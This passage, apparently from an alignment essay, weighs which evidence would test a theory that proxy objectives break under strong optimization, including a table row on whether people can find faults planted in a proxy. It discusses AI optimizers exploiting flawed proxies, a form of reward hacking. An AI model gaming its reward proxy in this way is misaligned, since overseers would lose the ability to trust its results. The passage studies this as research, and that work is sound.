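| Plant faults in a proxy and ask people to find them | People find fewer faults as optimizers get stronger | People keep finding the faults before they cause much harm |

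Testing a proxy in unfamiliar situations would bear most directly on Marklund and colleagues' theorem. If a proxy built from a modest amount of data withstood strong optimization in many new environments, preferences would seem to depend on broad features, and the information requirement could be small. Repeated failures would suggest that each new environment requires its own information.

Other evidence should change the forecast less than it may seem to. Another close fit over the first few nats would hardly help us choose between the parabola and the plateau. A good safety record among weak systems isn't strong evidence against Marklund and colleagues' theory either, because the theory also predicts that weak systems will be safe.
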